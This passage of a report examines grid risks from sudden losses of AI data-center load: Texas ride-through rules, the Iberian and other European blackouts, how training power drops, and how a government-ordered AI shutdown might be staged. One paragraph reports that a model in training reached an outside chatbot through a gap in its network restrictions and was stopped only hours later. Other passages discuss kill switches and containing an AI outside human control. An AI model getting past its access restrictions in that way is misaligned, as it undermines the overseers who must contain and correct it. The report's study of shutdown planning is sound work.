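TIEC, an association of large industrial consumers, criticized an earlier version in its *PGRR Comments* (2025). It argued that a fixed limit of 2,600 MW could amount to a moratorium on new connections across a whole region, and that the outcome would depend on models whose assumptions companies could not see. In its example, a factory with only 10 MW of sensitive equipment might be refused a connection because it raised the simulated loss from 2,591 to 2,601 MW.

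The higher limit eases this problem, and the later draft requires planners to consider grid improvements as well as the newest customer. The objection to hidden assumptions is harder to dismiss, because the simulated loss depends heavily on each site's settings. Market participants had also asked how much notice ERCOT would give before ordering a reduction, how long sites would have to comply, and how it would divide the reduction among them. In mid-2025, ERCOT replied that it was still working this out.

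Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reported in August that Texas had paused new data-center connections. The pause may also slow growth.

### The Texas ride-through rule

ERCOT's main long-term remedy is NOGRR 282, a rule that specifies the disturbances large computing sites must ride through. The state's utility commission approved it on July 9, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the full text.

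The Texas rule's voltage requirements are close to those PJM later drafted, including the two-second recovery and the restrictions on counting dips. The Texas rule is more lenient for the deepest dips. Below 0.35 per unit, it requires a site to stay connected for 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.25 seconds in PJM's draft. A normally cleared fault lasts less than half of that 0.15 seconds.

The frequency requirements go further than PJM's draft. Sites must stay connected for 299 seconds at up to 63.0 Hz, above the 61.8 Hz at which generators may disconnect immediately. The rule is therefore designed to keep computing load on the grid longer than generators when supply exceeds demand.

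ERCOT's simulations support the design. ERCOT (2025) reported that all electronic loads with similar capabilities stayed connected through more than 30 critical faults. In *Status Update*, Kang (2026) found that the grid performed better when load returned within two seconds after a fault. However, the lower-inertia test used about 174,000 MW·s of stored energy, and the Texas grid had fallen to 130,000 MW·s in 2024, so the test did not cover the most difficult hours.

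A temporary exception could allow a second wave of disconnections like the one in Virginia in July 2026. Until January 2028, a site may disconnect if voltage stays above 1.08 per unit for at least five seconds and its equipment needs the protection. A large loss of load or an ordered cut could raise local voltage that far.

The bigger gap is that the rule exempts sites that were already running or approved to draw power by November 14, 2025, as well as planned sites whose agreements and funding were far enough along. Huang says this excludes most existing computing loads and most of those planned for the near term. None of the sites in ERCOT's four groups meets the new standard. Exempt sites may have to reduce demand at times to protect the grid, according to ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026), and they lose the exemption if they make certain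 large modifications.

TIEC and the Texas Blockchain Council contested the rule, arguing that ERCOT had no authority to impose reliability standards on customers, and several companies called the rule retroactive. ERCOT rejected both claims in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026). The Data Center Coalition, with Google's support, asked for different thresholds and a later cutoff date for exemptions. Others doubted that suitable equipment was available. ERCOT made several changes but kept the November 2025 cutoff.

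The first facilities built to the standard will soon make it clearer whether owners can comply in practice. They were due to start operating in November 2026, according to Cooper (2026) in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*. Cooper runs ON.energy, a supplier to the industry, and has a commercial interest in such rules. Cooling equipment may be harder to adapt. In July 2026, the developer SB Energy proposed giving sites up to a year after opening to bring their cooling systems into compliance, and the proposal was pending in August (ERCOT, 2026).

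If a site fails to ride through a disturbance, its owner faces no immediate penalty and has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan, and normally 180 more to carry it out. If ERCOT decides that the site poses an imminent risk to the grid, it can order the site to disconnect and stay off until the owner has fixed the problem. The rule does not specify how gradually a site must reduce its demand after such an order.

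## Past blackouts that began with high voltage or surplus power

No public investigation has traced a blackout to a loss of data-center load. The grids in Virginia and Texas held through every recorded case, so the concern about larger losses rests partly on what has happened to other grids by other routes. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) warns that such losses could cascade to other loads and generators. In full, the feared chain of events is:

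1. A large load disappears. Frequency rises across the interconnection, and voltage rises near the lost load.
2. Generators disconnect to protect themselves from the high voltage or frequency.
3. The disconnected generation exceeds the lost load, so the surplus becomes a shortage and frequency falls.
4. Relays automatically shed load to stop the fall.
5. If that fails, the remaining generators disconnect and the grid goes dark.

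European grids have been through most of these steps since 2006, though none of the cases started with a loss of load.

### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring supply took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), the panel's briefing on its final report, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

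Voltage in Spain had fluctuated noticeably since 10:30 that morning. In the half hour before the blackout, power also began to swing, first within Spain and then between Iberia and the rest of Europe. Spanish and French operators damped these oscillations by switching on more lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. Both actions raised voltage by leaving the lines more lightly loaded, but it was still within Spain's operating range at that point.

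The collapse took less than a minute and a half:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
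| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting to France |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, a presentation of the panel's factual findings (Gouverneur, 2025), reports that Spain had lost about 2.5 GW of generation by 12:33:18 and Portugal had lost none. The loss was about a tenth of Spanish demand, and eleven seconds later the whole peninsula was without power.

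The Granada transformer was absorbing 165 MVAR of reactive power when it disconnected, so its loss raised the voltage further. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) traces how plants then disconnected one after another, each raising the voltage in the same way.

Voltage on the main grid would have given operators little warning of the first trip. The 400-kilovolt side of the transformer was at 417.9 kilovolts, or 1.045 per unit, well inside the Spanish limit. But the protection that acted was measuring the 220-kilovolt side, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. At Badajoz, the last readings before the trip were between 1.07 and 1.09 per unit. Virginia's generators withstood a similar voltage in July 2024, when Northern Virginia peaked at 1.07 per unit, close to a level at which Spanish plants disconnected.

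### Why voltage control failed

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that their reactive power stayed in constant proportion to their output. If such a plant cuts its output by half, it also absorbs half as much reactive power, even if voltage is already too high. Albustami and Taha calculate that the 500 MW reduction in the final minute removed about 100 MVAR of absorption. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had long required these plants to be capable of controlling voltage, but the grid operator planned to start using that capability only in late 2025.

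Spain therefore depended on conventional plants for automatic voltage control. At critical moments, several of them supplied less than 75% of the reactive power the operator had asked for, pv magazine reports. Spanish rules did not specify how quickly plants had to respond or penalize those that missed their targets. One unit in Andalusia was also out of service. The operator had replaced it overnight but concluded that morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

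Reactors could have absorbed the excess, but Spanish operators switched them by hand. They had disconnected some when voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel judged manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only automatic equipment, such as generators with voltage control, could have limited the voltage rise that quickly.

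The voltage margin was also small. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Some disconnected before the voltage reached those levels. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements, and that small solar installations, whose output the distribution companies could not see in real time, disconnected in large numbers.

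Accounts of the blackout differ mainly over responsibility. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blamed a series of circumstances that together far exceeded the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single element. The panel's findings also cover Red Eléctrica's own manual switching. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) cites the engineer Janusz Bialek, who points to unusually few conventional plants and to overvoltage protection thresholds that were too low. In all three accounts, high voltage disconnected generators faster than anyone could bring the voltage down.

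### Comparison with a data-center load loss

A weaker version of this feedback occurred in Northern Virginia in July 2026, when high voltage after the first load loss caused another 1,099 MW of data-center load to disconnect. Different equipment disconnected in Spain, but in both places each disconnection raised voltage further. Lightly loaded lines also contributed in both cases. Spain's operators had reduced the flow on their lines gradually by cutting exports, whereas a sudden loss of load reduces it immediately.

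The initial disturbance in Spain was not especially large. The 500 MW reduction and the Granada trip together removed about 265 MVAR of reactive power absorption. Virginia lost 1,500 MW of data-center load in July 2024 without a cascade. If data centers draw about a third as much reactive power as real power, that loss removed nearly twice as much absorption as the events in Spain. The grid's ability to respond probably mattered more than the size of the initial disturbance.

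A load loss also differs from the Iberian sequence in its effect on frequency. Spain was short of power from the first trip, and each later trip made the shortage worse. After a load loss, the first generators to disconnect reduce the surplus. If 3,800 MW of load disappeared, more than 3,800 MW of generation would have to disconnect before the interconnection as a whole ran short of power. Those disconnections don't relieve the high voltage, so an operator who watched only frequency could miss the danger.

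Iberia was also unusually easy to isolate, because only a few lines connect it to France. PJM has many more ties to its neighbors, and Texas already runs as a separate grid.

American generators should be better at holding voltage down than Spain's were. In July 2026, the response of one generator near the lost load was about as large as the whole initial shock in Spain. Every plant on the Texas transmission grid, including wind, solar and battery plants, has to control voltage automatically, according to *Grid Transition and Performance* (Huang, 2025). Huang still lists the ride-through of large electronic loads among ERCOT's work related to the Iberian blackout, as part of preventing large power imbalances.

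### Load shedding while voltage is high

Well-documented blackouts that began because load shedding overshot are hard to find. The closest example is again the Iberian blackout, in which load shedding worsened the voltage problem but did not create a surplus of power.

As frequency fell, the Spanish and Portuguese defense plans automatically disconnected load, including the pumps at Spain's pumped-storage plants. Albustami and Taha report that the shedding worked correctly at the transmission level, but that overvoltage was widespread before and during it. They list the disconnection of load and pumps among the events that raised voltage in the final minute. The relays responded only to frequency. Shedding load counters a fall in frequency, but because the lines were already lightly loaded, it also raised the voltage that was disconnecting the generators. The expert panel recommends updating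 defense plans to deal with fast voltage changes.

Automatic load shedding is therefore a weaker last safeguard against this kind of collapse. If a sudden loss of load caused high voltage, which then led to a power shortage, shedding would remove still more load from a grid where voltage was already too high, and it might not stop the collapse.

Smaller blocks should at least make frequency overshoot less likely. According to Huang, after the 2021 winter storm ERCOT changed its program from three stages to five over the same frequency range.

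### Regions left with a surplus in 2006 and 2021

The continental European grid has twice broken into separate regions, some of which suddenly had too much generation because they could no longer export the surplus. This affects frequency in the same way as losing load. Europe's grid runs at 50 Hz, so the table also gives the proportional value on a 60 Hz grid.

| Region | Imbalance | Most extreme frequency | Equivalent at 60 Hz |
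|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, 2006 | 10 GW surplus | 51.4 Hz | 61.7 Hz |
| West, 2006 | 8.9 GW shortage | 49.0 Hz | 58.8 Hz |
| Southeast, 2021 | 5.8 GW surplus | 50.6 Hz | 60.7 Hz |
| Northwest, 2021 | 5.8 GW shortage | 49.74 Hz | 59.7 Hz |

On the evening of November 4, 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double-circuit line. Another line was then so close to its protection setting that a small change in flow disconnected it and started a cascade. The grid split into three at about 10:10 p.m., according to *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the final report by UCTE, ENTSO-E's predecessor. Before the split, the northeastern region had been sending large amounts of power west.

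Frequency there reached a level equivalent to 61.7 Hz, just below the 61.8 Hz above which North American generators may disconnect immediately. In a slide presentation, Bialek (2024) attributes the end of the rise to automatic frequency control and to generators sensitive to high frequency disconnecting.

Generators in the northeastern region then reconnected without the operators' control, so frequency stayed high for a long time and high-voltage lines became severely overloaded. Most grid operators had no real-time data on plants connected to local distribution networks, so they could not tell how much generation was coming back. The three regions were running as one grid again 38 minutes after the split.

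The western region was 8.9 GW short after the split, and the falling frequency then deepened the shortage by causing 10.7 GW of generation to disconnect, according to Bialek. More than 15 million households lost power, but load shedding and reserves prevented a collapse.

The split of the European grid on January 8, 2021 began with the failure of an overloaded connection inside a Croatian substation. Warm weather and the Orthodox Christmas holiday had lowered demand in the Balkans, and the southeast was exporting heavily. When the southeast separated from the rest of the continent, its frequency rose at 0.3 Hz per second, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021). By the swing equation, that rate implies stored energy of roughly 480,000 MW·s, nearly four times the Texas low for 2024.

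Ordinary governor action stopped much of the frequency rise. Above 50.2 Hz, many plants also switched to a different control mode and cut their output further. In Turkey, an automatic scheme disconnected another 975 MW of generation. Frequency peaked at 50.6 Hz and settled between 50.2 and 50.3 Hz, according to *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), an update from PSE, the Polish grid operator. Operators rejoined the two regions about an hour later, with no major loss of load.

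About 5.2 GW of generation disconnected across the two regions, although frequency never left the range of 49 to 51 Hz that new European plants must tolerate. Older plants could follow looser national rules, but some of the plants that disconnected broke the rules that applied to them. The frequency thresholds in a standard therefore do not reliably predict when generators will disconnect.

Both surplus regions survived imbalances larger than the 3.8 GW that PJM lost in July 2026. This is good evidence that a large grid can absorb a surplus of several gigawatts if its plants cut output quickly. We can infer little from these cases about local voltage, because the surplus was spread over several countries rather than concentrated in a few counties. Surplus regions also do not always survive. When Turkey's grid split in two on March 31, 2015, the eastern part began with too much generation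 and collapsed along with the west.

### How likely a cascade is

The Iberian blackout proves that overvoltage can bring down a large grid within seconds. Nobody can calculate from it how often a given loss of load would cause a blackout, because periods of high voltage that a grid survives usually leave no public record.

North Macedonia lost nearly all its load, about 485 MW, shortly before 5 a.m. on May 18, 2025, less than three weeks after the Iberian blackout. Demand was low, and lightly loaded lines were feeding reactive power into the grid. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) explains that overvoltage protection disconnected the transformers linking the 400-kilovolt grid to the 110-kilovolt network, which serves all customers. The first two disconnected at 2:26 a.m. Operators reconnected both, but the transformers tripped again and further attempts failed.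 The 400-kilovolt grid stayed in service throughout.

Balkan Green Energy News notes in its summary of the findings that the same kind of overvoltage had occurred on earlier nights without a blackout. Voltage also exceeded 420 kilovolts in the neighboring countries that day, and none of them had a blackout. Forecasts had predicted the overvoltage at every 400-kilovolt substation in the country.

Virginia's record is also reassuring, but short. Data centers there have dropped roughly 1,500 MW or more three times without causing generators to trip in a cascade. Even if one in four such losses caused a cascade, three in a row without one would still happen about 42% of the time. The record also includes no much larger losses.

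Simulating a specific grid at a given moment can assess the risk of such a blackout better than counting past events. Albustami and Taha propose a method that calculates, from the grid's present state, whether a possible event, such as a generator trip or a loss of load, would bring voltage to any generator's trip setting before automatic controls could respond. They tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 substations or connection points that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The method flagged every event that caused a second trip within the time the relays take to act.

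An operator could apply the same calculation to a planned load cut if it knew the generators' settings. Those settings may be hard to get. Gouverneur reports that the Iberian panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generation and distribution companies, even after a national blackout.

### Conditions that raise the risk

Transmission lines were lightly loaded in both overvoltage blackouts. In North Macedonia, this was because demand was low on a spring night. Spain's blackout came at midday, after operators had reduced exports and switched on extra lines, so time of day alone is a poor guide to the risk. Abruptly dropping data-center load would also reduce the loading on the lines, and would do the most harm when they were already lightly loaded.

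The number of plants that control voltage automatically matters as much. Spain had plenty of generation running, but much of it could not respond to voltage. Starting voltage also matters, since a grid already at 1.07 per unit has much less room for a further rise than one at 1.02. Switching speed matters too, because reactors that must be connected manually are of no use in a cascade that lasts half a minute.

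Disconnecting a transmission line can help or harm grid stability. In 2006, switching off one line left another close to overload and led to the split of the European grid. Disconnecting a line also weakens the local grid, so the same loss of load changes the voltage more. But it can lower voltage too, and operators in North Macedonia had to disconnect two cross-border lines before they could restore supply. An operator preparing for a large cut in load would have to check both effects before disconnecting any line.

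Heavy power flows between regions are a separate risk. Both European splits began with overloaded equipment on a grid carrying large exports. If a region suddenly lost load and the surplus power flowed out over lines already near their limits, those lines could disconnect, leaving the region isolated with too much generation.

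## Tests of how fast AI computing can be slowed or stopped

When software stops an AI training run, the run's power demand may disappear almost as fast as if a breaker had opened. Ordinary training causes smaller drops every few seconds. Engineers have developed ways to smooth these drops, and companies have tested how quickly a data center can cut its demand on request.

### Why training power moves in steps

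A large training run uses tens of thousands of synchronized chips. Each chip processes its own share of the data, then they all exchange results, and none can start the next round until the exchange is complete. A chip draws close to its rated power while calculating and may draw little more than idle power during the exchange.

*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, reports that the power draw of an Nvidia H100 chip falls by 80% almost instantly when it begins exchanging data with other chips. It estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating. The swing grows with the number of chips, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts it at about 67 MW for 100,000 H100s.

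A crash or a stop command has the same effect, except that power draw does not recover a moment later. Jensen and colleagues write that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. If a single job were running on computing hardware that draws 1,000 MW, a crash could therefore remove 800 to 950 MW of load at one location.

Chips that answer users' requests do not pulse together in this way, because the requests are independent. But a stop command sent to all of them at once would still cut their power demand quickly.

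### The danger from repeated swings

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia measured the power draw of a large production job and found that most of the variation repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. They report swings of tens of megawatts within one data center and expect swings of hundreds of megawatts as jobs grow.

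Parts of the grid naturally oscillate at certain frequencies, and a load that pulses at a matching rate can make those oscillations grow. Below about 1 Hz, generators in distant regions can swing against each other, and between 1 and 2.5 Hz, generators in the same plant or neighboring plants can do the same. From about 7 Hz upward, the shaft connecting a turbine to its generator can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues or breaks.

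Choukse and colleagues cite a January 2019 incident in which a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that stopped only when the plant went out of service. The source was about 200 MW. The event caused no serious disruption, but the synchronized part of a large training load could be much bigger.

Two engineers at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, have examined the same risk from the generators' side. Their presentation, *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026), lists oscillations already seen in the field, including one at 23 Hz in Texas and one at about 14.7 Hz in Dominion's territory. In their worked example, a shaft can endure a continuous torque variation of 10% of its rating and resonance amplifies the disturbance tenfold, so a 100 MW generator could tolerate a continuous swing of only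 1 MW at its terminals. Real limits are hard to set because generator owners cannot say exactly how much variation their machines can take.

A halt would end these swings, but it risks one large, sudden drop in load. Some of the equipment developed to smooth the swings could also make that drop more gradual.

### Filler work, chip limits and batteries

Choukse and colleagues tested a program called Firefly, which runs meaningless calculations on a chip whenever the chip's real work pauses. Firefly could hold power as high as the chip's rated maximum, and it slowed training by less than 5%. But it wasted energy and occupied other processors, which had to check the chips' activity every millisecond. A fault in the meaningless calculations could also crash the training run.

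Nvidia's GB200 chips have a similar function built in. The operator sets how fast power may rise and fall, the minimum power during a job, and how long the chip holds that minimum after its work stops. In a test with an artificial workload, the chips held a minimum of 65% of rated power after the work ended, then ramped down at the programmed rate. In a simulation based on the recorded training job, a 90% minimum increased energy use by 10.5%. The function also wears out with use, and power can still vary by at least 20% of the chip's rating.

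The delay and the ramp could let an operator stop a model immediately while power demand falls more slowly, because the chip keeps burning power to stay at its minimum power level after the real computation has stopped.

Batteries can do the same without deliberately wasting energy, by charging when the chips' demand falls. Choukse and colleagues simulated batteries in each rack of servers and found that the batteries could smooth the swings in power demand during training. They judged it too expensive to make the batteries big enough for the rare occasions when a whole job starts or ends, and recommended chip controls for those.

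Jensen and colleagues are more optimistic about batteries. They built a 10 kW prototype that spread an 80% drop over 30 seconds or more without needing software to trigger it. The energy involved appears modest. If 800 MW of demand disappeared and batteries smoothed the drop into a steady 30-second decline, they would absorb about 3.3 MWh. A ten-minute decline would require them to absorb about 67 MWh. Power is the harder requirement, since the batteries would have to start absorbing 800 MW almost instantly and would need spare capacity to charge.

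Turbine governors can respond within 30 seconds, but planned changes in generation take longer. According to Jensen and colleagues, a fast gas turbine might change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute. At that rate, 20 turbines would need two to four minutes to cut their combined output by 800 MW.

The prototype is also far smaller than the equipment it would serve, since a modern AI rack can draw more than 100 kW. One large battery could serve the whole site instead, but Jensen and colleagues warn that it would be expensive and create a single point of failure. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls designing battery controls an open challenge, which is consistent with the overreaction of Texas batteries in July 2026.

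These methods can adjust a site's demand only while it is drawing power from the grid, so none of them helps if a utility opens the breaker that feeds the site.

### Field trials of deliberate cuts

Emerald AI, which makes software for controlling data-center power, ran the best-documented trials. The software lowers the power limits on chips, pauses jobs or gives them fewer chips. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first field trial, held in Phoenix in May 2025. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster trial in London.

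| | Phoenix | London |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 256 Nvidia A100 | 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra |
| Approximate power | 100 kW (chips' combined rating) | 130 kW |
| Sustained cut | 25% for 3 hours | 10–40% for 2 to 10 hours |
| Speed | Planned 15-minute ramp | About 30% in 40 seconds; 40% in about a minute |

In Phoenix, two local utilities set the requirements, which included restoring demand gradually so that it did not jump above its earlier level. The company also re-enacted a 2020 emergency in California, first cutting demand by 15% and then by a further 10%. Across 33 experiments, every job stayed within its agreed level of service, which allowed the most flexible jobs to lose up to half their normal output. The software did not slow the least flexible jobs, such as real-time responses to users.

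The London trial is better evidence of how AI computing would respond in an emergency. EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 events over five days, some with no warning. One copied the sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019, and that event produced the 40-second cut. The software met all of its more than 200 power targets, and the most important jobs ran at nearly full speed because other jobs absorbed the reductions.

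These results are stronger than an ordinary product claim because grid companies helped choose the targets. But Emerald AI's staff developed the software and wrote most of both papers. The Phoenix results rely on the chips' own power readings, while the London team could check its chip readings against rack meters. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* presents the London trial as a way to stabilize the world's grids, a much broader claim than a test on a 130 kW cluster can prove.

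Williams and colleagues also moved 10% of a Virginia cluster's live requests to a cluster in Illinois during a winter peak on Dominion's system. Shifting requests could relieve a local grid problem but would not help in a halt, because the computing continues elsewhere.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), a company's account of its own power controls, reports that servers receive and apply a new chip power limit in less than a second. Reading the power meters usually takes about another second, with rare delays of up to 4.5 seconds. In one test, engineers lowered the limit on one part of the power supply by 22%, and the average power of the low-priority servers there fell by about 7%. Commands can therefore reach servers in a large cluster quickly, but the test did not reduce the whole site's power.

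Commercial interest in flexible demand is growing. Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia launched an alliance in September 2026. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) argues that flexible data centers could connect to the grid sooner, which gives developers a reason to install the controls. In June 2026, however, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that utilities and data centers were still looking for common operating guidelines.

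### What a controlled ramp-down needs

A training run can resume without losing work only if its state has been saved in a checkpoint. In Phoenix, the software made jobs save a checkpoint immediately before pausing. Colangelo and colleagues treated the time this took as negligible because training jobs often run for days. That is reasonable for a planned three-hour cut, but the time could matter in a halt that has to finish within a minute. An operator could instead fall back on the last routine checkpoint and lose the work done since then.

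Saving a checkpoint can cause the sudden power drop that a ramp-down is meant to avoid. Choukse and colleagues note that the chips' main computing circuits sit idle or underused while the run saves its state. If every job on a campus began saving at once, much of the demand could disappear at the start of the ramp-down. The operator would have to stagger the saves or limit the drop with power floors or batteries.

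Lowering the chips' power limits is the quickest step and can start before any job stops. Limits alone cannot bring demand close to zero, so the operator then has to pause jobs or shut them down. A single training run is harder to reduce in pieces than the mixed jobs in the trials, because its chips need one another's results. Pausing a quarter of them would stall the rest, and slowing a few would slow the whole run. Lowering all the limits together avoids this problem.

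Cooling should come down last, because the chips keep producing heat until their power has fallen. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20–50% to the hardware's power draw, so a site with hardware drawing 1,000 MW would have another 200 to 500 MW of load. Some of that would decline later, which would soften the initial drop. The published trials measured power at the chips and racks, so they provide no timings for cooling.

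### OpenAI's 35-second stop

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

When a job next requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job is still allowed to run and rejects the request if it is not, according to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

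Neither 凤凰网 nor the Japanese report discussed below mentions the effect on power. The chips that were producing output would probably fall to near idle unless they were given another job. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a task, the chips that update the model would soon run out of new attempts and go idle too. If 800 MW of demand declined evenly over 35 seconds, it would fall by about 23 MW a second, much more gradually than a drop within milliseconds. But if the stored permissions all expired together, most of the demand could still drop at once.

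The system may not stop every kind of training. The jobs 凤凰网 lists include reinforcement learning, evaluation and data processing, but not pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from existing data. Pretraining does not depend on the model's own output, so blocking that output might not interrupt it.

A safety feature could also cause an accidental loss of load. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, it rejects all requests from the jobs it covers, which include all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. This design makes sense for containing a dangerous model, but one software fault could idle many chips at once. The number of megawatts this would remove is not public.

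The 35 seconds also exclude the time taken to decide to stop. On September 20, 2026, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job was not stopped until about two and a half hours had passed, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Power records from that pause would be valuable evidence about a real halt, but none appear to be public.

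### From 130 kilowatts to a gigawatt

A 1 GW campus draws about 7,700 times as much power as the London cluster. The largest rapid cut there removed about 52 kW, too little to noticeably affect the British grid. The trials therefore tested whether software could control demand, but provide no evidence about how generators or local voltage would respond to a gigawatt cut.

The trials also stopped well short of zero power use. Emerald AI's software kept important jobs running and cut back flexible ones, whereas a full halt would stop everything. A full halt is easier in one respect, because operators don't have to protect any job's speed. But its last stage involves steps that the trials did not test, such as shutting down the most important jobs and then the cooling.

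Large campuses could provide some of the missing evidence without a special trial, because training runs there already pause, crash and end. Recordings from the grid connection would show how quickly the whole site's demand falls and how much remains. However, *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* (Marshall, 2026) reported in May that operators are not usually required to share data on sharp power swings.

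## Would an ordered halt have to be staged?

A halt at one AI campus could probably happen all at once, but a halt covering 5 GW in Texas would have to be staged, because ERCOT estimates that the grid there can safely lose at most 3.2 GW at a time. Nobody has published such a limit for Northern Virginia, but cutting 6 GW there would be over one and a half times the largest load loss on record. Staging would add between ten minutes and nearly two hours, depending on the grid's condition.

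### Who has proposed cutting the power

Elon Musk has suggested that governments should have a contingency plan to cut power to the largest AI server centers. According to The Daily Wire, he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that this might be necessary if people lost control of a very powerful AI and the normal ways of stopping it, such as administrator passwords, no longer worked.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) want governments to be able to shut down a data center that is running an AI outside human control. They consider this relatively straightforward if the AI has not spread beyond data centers. If it has spread to personal computers, they suggest studying options that include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

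*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes responses that scale with an incident's severity. The mildest affect at most one data center. More severe incidents would justify shutting down groups of data centers or whole cloud regions, and the most extreme would justify shutting down power infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects the scale of the response to jump sharply beyond a single data center, because an incident too big for one site would probably involve many sites rather than two or three. If so, a government would usually face either a small cut that needs no staging or a very large one.

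Legislators in two countries have drafted shutdown powers. In June 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons that the country had no means to "pull the plug" on data centers in an AI emergency, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Sobel (2026) tabled an amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, that would let a minister order data centers to shut down if AI had contributed to a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones also proposed emergency powers to shut down data centers, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

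The British government rejected such proposals in September. It argued that cutting off access in Britain would achieve little while people in other countries could still build or offer the same models, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

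None of these texts specifies a shutdown sequence that would protect the grid. Sobel's amendment, Lieu's bill, and Barnett and colleagues all omit an order in which sites would stop, a limit on how many megawatts could be dropped at once, and a duty to warn the grid operator. Gruetzemacher mentions both staged and rapid shutdown of infrastructure in a footnote, but ranks the responses by the severity of the incident, not by what the grid can withstand.

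The two legislative texts contain provisions that a staging plan could use. Lieu's bill would require the department to consider a graduated response, such as reducing a system's computing power before suspending it, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Sobel's amendment would require secure communication channels and regular emergency exercises, which could include the grid operator.

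An order under Lieu's bill would go to the AI company, not to a utility. If several companies complied within the same minute by stopping their software, the grid operator might first learn of the order when its meters showed the drop in load. Leaving the breakers closed would not help, because stopping the software can remove load almost as fast as opening them.

Utilities already disconnect customers on instruction. A Texas law passed in June 2025 provides for cutting off large users such as data centers when demand is excessive, according to GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* (2025). The law is a precedent for ordered cuts, but it applies during shortages, when losing load helps the grid. An AI emergency could also come when generation and demand are in balance.

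### The argument for staging

Proposals to switch off a dangerous AI usually assume that people can do it "without creating an even greater hazard", as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The argument for staging is that a large, abrupt cut could create such a hazard. It rests on four premises:

1. The load is large and concentrated.
2. Cutting it all at once exceeds what the local grid can tolerate.
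3. The resulting outage would seriously harm other people.
4. Staging costs little time.

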